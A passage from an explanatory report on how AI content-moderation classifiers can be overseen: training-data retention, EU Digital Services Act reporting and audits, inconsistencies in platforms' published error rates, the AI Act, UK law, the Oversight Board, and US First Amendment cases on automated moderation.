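Companies keep track of their training data in several ways, none of which fully solves this problem. Many store a description of the data separately, but this does not protect the data. Others record a database query with fixed dates and run it again later, which gives a different result if some posts have disappeared. A complete snapshot lets engineers repeat the training but conflicts with duties to delete data. Winder and colleagues found that snapshots mainly suit vendors whose datasets rarely change, not large platforms. For some illegal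 material, a platform may never hold the data, and an authorised outside body trains the model on its behalf.

Suppose the discussion site deletes its training comments after a year. Two months later, users complain that the classifier flags harmless posts about football. An overseer could confirm the fault by running the model on new football posts, if the site had kept the model. The overseer might also learn from the record that a keyword search had brought in many football comments. But without the training comments, nobody could count how many of the football comments had been labelled as harassment, or retrain the model without them to test whether they caused the fault.

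Before deleting the comments, the team could save how often common words appeared under each label, along with error rates for different groups and topics. These figures would reveal much less about individual users than the comments do. They would help with the football complaint, but not with a complaint about sarcasm, which word counts can't identify. The team could also collect new comments by the same method and train another model, though differences between the two models might come from changes in what people post.

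Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators to state any limits on how long they may keep data about people, and how they will enforce those limits. If the harassment record included the deletion date, an overseer would know how long they had to examine the original comments.

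## Outside oversight: reporting duties, audits and courts

A company can carefully document how it built a classifier and keep the record secret. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) limits this secrecy by requiring platforms to publish error rates and by giving auditors, regulators and some researchers access to more information.

### What the Digital Services Act opens up

Article 15, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online services, except those run by the smallest firms, to issue regular reports with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months and break these indicators down by the EU's 24 official languages.

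At first, companies chose their own formats. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. A platform must report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system, for example each classifier. It must also describe the parameters it set, explain how it calculated the figures, and publish a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as prevalence. Where possible, it should say how error rates vary between groups, such as demographic categories.

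The instructions are unclear about recall. They refer to recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the violations that software did not remove, and the platform has to decide where to look for those. A random sample of all posts will probably reveal more of them than a list of posts that moderators later took down.

Two other articles give some outsiders more access. Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditor access to all relevant data. Article 40 lets the Commission and national regulators demand the data they need to check compliance, and explanations of how an algorithmic system is designed and tested. According to a recital, one of the introductory passages that help people interpret the act, the data may include training data for moderation systems where appropriate. Approved researchers can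 also request data to study systemic risks, such as effects on free expression.

| Choice | What the largest platforms must publish | What auditors or regulators could also ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Their rules, and the purposes of automated moderation | The definition behind each classifier, and why the team chose it |
| Labelling guidelines | Nothing specific, apart from a description of moderators' training | The guidelines |
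| Training data | Nothing specific | Sources, samples and labels |
| Metric and threshold | Accuracy, precision and recall, and a description of the system's parameters | The team's target, exact thresholds and test results |

The last column is an interpretation of broad powers, because neither article names guidelines or labels. A company could argue that a particular document is not needed to check its compliance.

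### Reported error rates

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first standardised reports from eight platforms. Most of the reported figures look excellent, but the three numbers from each platform can be used to work out what kind of content it tested. If *b* is the share of violations in the tested content, then

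1 − accuracy = *b* × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

The first term in the brackets counts misses and the second counts wrongful flags. The last column of the table gives the *b* that each platform's figures imply.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
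| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

The calculation assumes that a platform measured all three numbers on the same content. Snapchat can't have done so, because accuracy could not fall much below 90% with its precision and recall. The company may have averaged the results of several systems.

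If the assumption holds for the others, Facebook tested its systems on almost entirely harmless content, and X on mostly violating content. X's higher precision therefore doesn't show that its systems are better, because precision rises with the share of violations in the test set. Facebook's accuracy presumably rounds up to 100%, but it is no more informative, since its systems missed nearly half of the violations.

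TikTok's recall figure seems to be the share of violating content that its automated systems handled without human review. Social Media Today puts that share at 93.8% for the same half-year and reports that 97.6% of automated decisions proved correct. TikTok gave the same two figures as its recall and precision. If the 93.8% is a share of the violations TikTok found, it leaves out those that nobody found, and a platform could raise it just by using fewer human reviewers.

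YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its systems caught 15 in every 10,000 violations, whereas YouTube reported 99.96% recall for ads. This gap is more likely to come from different methods of calculation than from a difference in quality.

Even figures from the same company can be hard to reconcile. Meta put its worldwide precision in the third quarter of 2025 at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its EU reports for the second half of that year gave 96% and 97%, respectively. Mistakes might be rarer in the EU, or the lower figures might include more human decisions.

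In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy criticises DSA reporting for lacking metrics such as precision and recall. The largest platforms now have to report both, but readers can't compare the results without knowing how each platform chose its test content.

### Spam, harassment and language

An overall error rate is also a poor guide to the error rate for a particular harm. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists removals of posts and other unpaid content in the EU during the first half of 2025.

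| Category | Removed | Removed automatically | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 10,881,509 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 2,699,160 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 453,083 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 199,250 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 75,997 | 11% |
| All categories | 23,800,120 | 19,339,681 | 81% |

Harassment accounts for 1% of the automated removals, and spam for 56%. If half of the automated harassment removals were mistakes, Facebook's overall precision would be only about half a percentage point lower than if all of them were correct. Some automated removals come from tools that detect copies of known content, not from classifiers.

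The breakdown by language should reveal whether a classifier works worse in, say, Portuguese than in English. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages and X only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. (The study contradicts itself on LinkedIn, which it describes once as covering 22 languages and once as reporting by country.)

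Figures for each country can hide differences between languages, which figures for each language are meant to show. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of violations in French and 50% in Dutch. If Belgian violations were split equally between the two languages, the platform would report a recall of 70% for Belgium, and readers couldn't tell from that figure that Dutch speakers were getting much worse protection.

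Under the Commission's instructions, a platform leaves a post out of its language figures if the violation is only in the images. Snapchat said that it generally does not track the language of content, and that it cannot do so for some types of content.

### Two public records of the same decisions

The DSA also requires platforms to send a "statement of reasons" to a public database whenever they restrict content. The eight platforms sent 630 million of these in the second half of 2025. The European Commission says the new report format makes it easy to compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms.

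Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with the database and found large discrepancies. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative under its own rules, a number that should be the same in the reports and the database.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
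| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The records are also inconsistent about which decisions software made. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X acted on practically all of the content the day it was posted. They suspect that separate teams produce X's two records, since its reports were among the best and its database entries the worst.

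An overseer who wanted to sample a classifier's decisions could not rely on these labels to find them. The statements also don't include the content itself or a link to it. A reader can see that a platform removed a post for harassment, but not whether the author was quoting a threat she had received.

Appeals offer another indirect check. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. The figure leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged.

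### What auditors and researchers can check

Zornetta (2026) writes that critics have long said platforms' transparency reports serve public relations more than accountability. She considers the Article 37 audits one of the DSA's most important innovations because they address outsiders' inability to verify what platforms disclosed.

An auditor could estimate precision and recall by having independent reviewers apply the platform's guidelines to random samples of removed and remaining posts. The auditor could also compare the guidelines with the published rules, and might find that the labellers had followed a narrower or broader concept than the one users were told about.

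Auditors mainly check whether the platform met its legal duties, and the DSA sets no minimum for precision or recall. A platform could honestly report that its classifier performs poorly and still comply with Article 15. Each platform also selects and pays its own auditor, so the auditor has some reason to avoid losing the client.

KPMG (2026), which advises companies on such matters, found that audit results are steadily improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting "remain challenging". Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), which responds to its audit for the year to May 2025, includes an item on the reporting duties in Article 42(2). Audits therefore examine these reports, but they did not prevent the discrepancies that Trujillo and colleagues later found.

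Researchers have had trouble getting even public data. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access to information already visible on their platforms, such as the number of likes on a post. It also preliminarily found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions did not comply with the DSA. Training data would be harder to obtain, because a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create security risks.

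### The EU AI Act and British law

The EU AI Act comes closer to covering all four choices. Under Article 10, developers of "high-risk" systems must examine where their data came from, how people labelled them, and what they are supposed to measure, which resembles a question about construct validity. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the main design choices and the reasons for them, the labelling procedures, what the system is designed to optimise, and the metrics used to test it.

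These duties do not apply yet, and most moderation classifiers will fall outside them. The act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, but not ordinary content moderation. A classifier could qualify if an employer used it to screen job applicants' social media posts, but the same model would not if a forum used it to remove posts. Even for high-risk systems, the documentation is meant for the authorities, not the public.

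In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom broad powers to demand information. Ofcom can require a company to carry out a test or demonstration and appoint an outside expert to report on it. In principle, Ofcom could require a platform to run its harassment classifier on posts that quote abuse and hand over the results. It can also specify what certain large services must include in their transparency reports. Companies that break the law face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

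### Review without legal force

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, reviews the company's moderation decisions. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. In 2021 it ruled on a Brazilian Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms that Meta's software had removed for nudity, although the rules allowed nudity to raise awareness of the disease. The Board recommended that Meta tell users when software has removed their content and regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals. It also asked Meta to publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers later reversed.

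Another case concerned a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. A reviewer had wrongly added it to a bank of banned images, and matching software then removed copies wherever users posted them. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. The Board recommended that Meta reassess banned images when users often win appeals over their removal. A high rate of successful appeals could also help find faults in classifiers.

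Meta reports on its own progress with these recommendations. In an update for the second half of 2025, it cited its DSA reports as one of the ways it had disclosed more about government requests. A legal duty can therefore help a company carry out a voluntary commitment.

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues have proposed that a public process, rather than the companies, collect and label the examples used to train harmful-content classifiers, and they have piloted the idea with political hate speech in India. Outsiders could then inspect and debate the concept, the guidelines and the data before a platform enforced the result. The organisers would still have to decide whose labels to follow. Each platform would choose its own threshold, so two platforms using the same training set could remove very different numbers of posts.

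*Better Feeds* (2025), a report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls on platforms to disclose the metrics they use to judge their product teams. The report is about recommender systems, but the idea applies equally to moderation. Outsiders could learn, for example, whether managers reward a team only for reducing prevalence, which they cannot tell from a published precision figure.

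### Whose choice it is when AI removes "hateful" posts

In the United States, the extent of such oversight depends partly on whether moderation counts as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not examined the full range of services the laws covered. The majority nevertheless said that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards.

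Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about automation. She wrote that the First Amendment protects people's decision to remove posts supporting a particular candidate, even if they build an algorithm to find the posts and software does most of the deleting, because the software carries out a human choice. She then asked what would happen if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and simply ask it to remove "hateful" content. If a large language model determines what "hateful" means, she suggested, a court might doubt that any person made the expressive choice, but she left the question open.

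On one reading, the owners in her second example still made a choice. They decided that hateful posts don't belong on their site, picked a model, and kept using it after seeing what it removed. A newspaper owner who tells an editor to reject hateful letters doesn't lose constitutional protection by leaving the details to the editor.

The other reading is that the editor, unlike the model, has free speech rights of her own. If the instruction is a single word, most of the concept comes from the model's training. The owners might not be able to say why the model treats one joke as hateful and another as harmless, which makes the result harder to describe as their message. On this view, a state would have more freedom to regulate the removals.

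Most real systems fall between the two examples. A team that writes a detailed policy, adds exceptions, and checks the model's answers against labels from its own staff has made many of the decisions itself. Its records would probably help it argue that the classifier carries out human choices.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to treat TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. It therefore held that the federal law protecting platforms from liability for their users' posts did not cover those recommendations. Platforms that claim an algorithm's choices as their own expression may now face lawsuits over them.

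In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Later that year, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, another appeals court considered California's limits on personalised feeds for children and held that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on the facts about how it works. None of these three cases involved a model set up to remove hateful posts.

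The First Amendment can also limit reporting duties. Reddit's definition of harassment, quoted in the first section, comes from a report required by a California law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court held that parts of this law probably violated the First Amendment, including the requirement that companies report whether and how they define categories such as hate speech and harassment. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce those parts.
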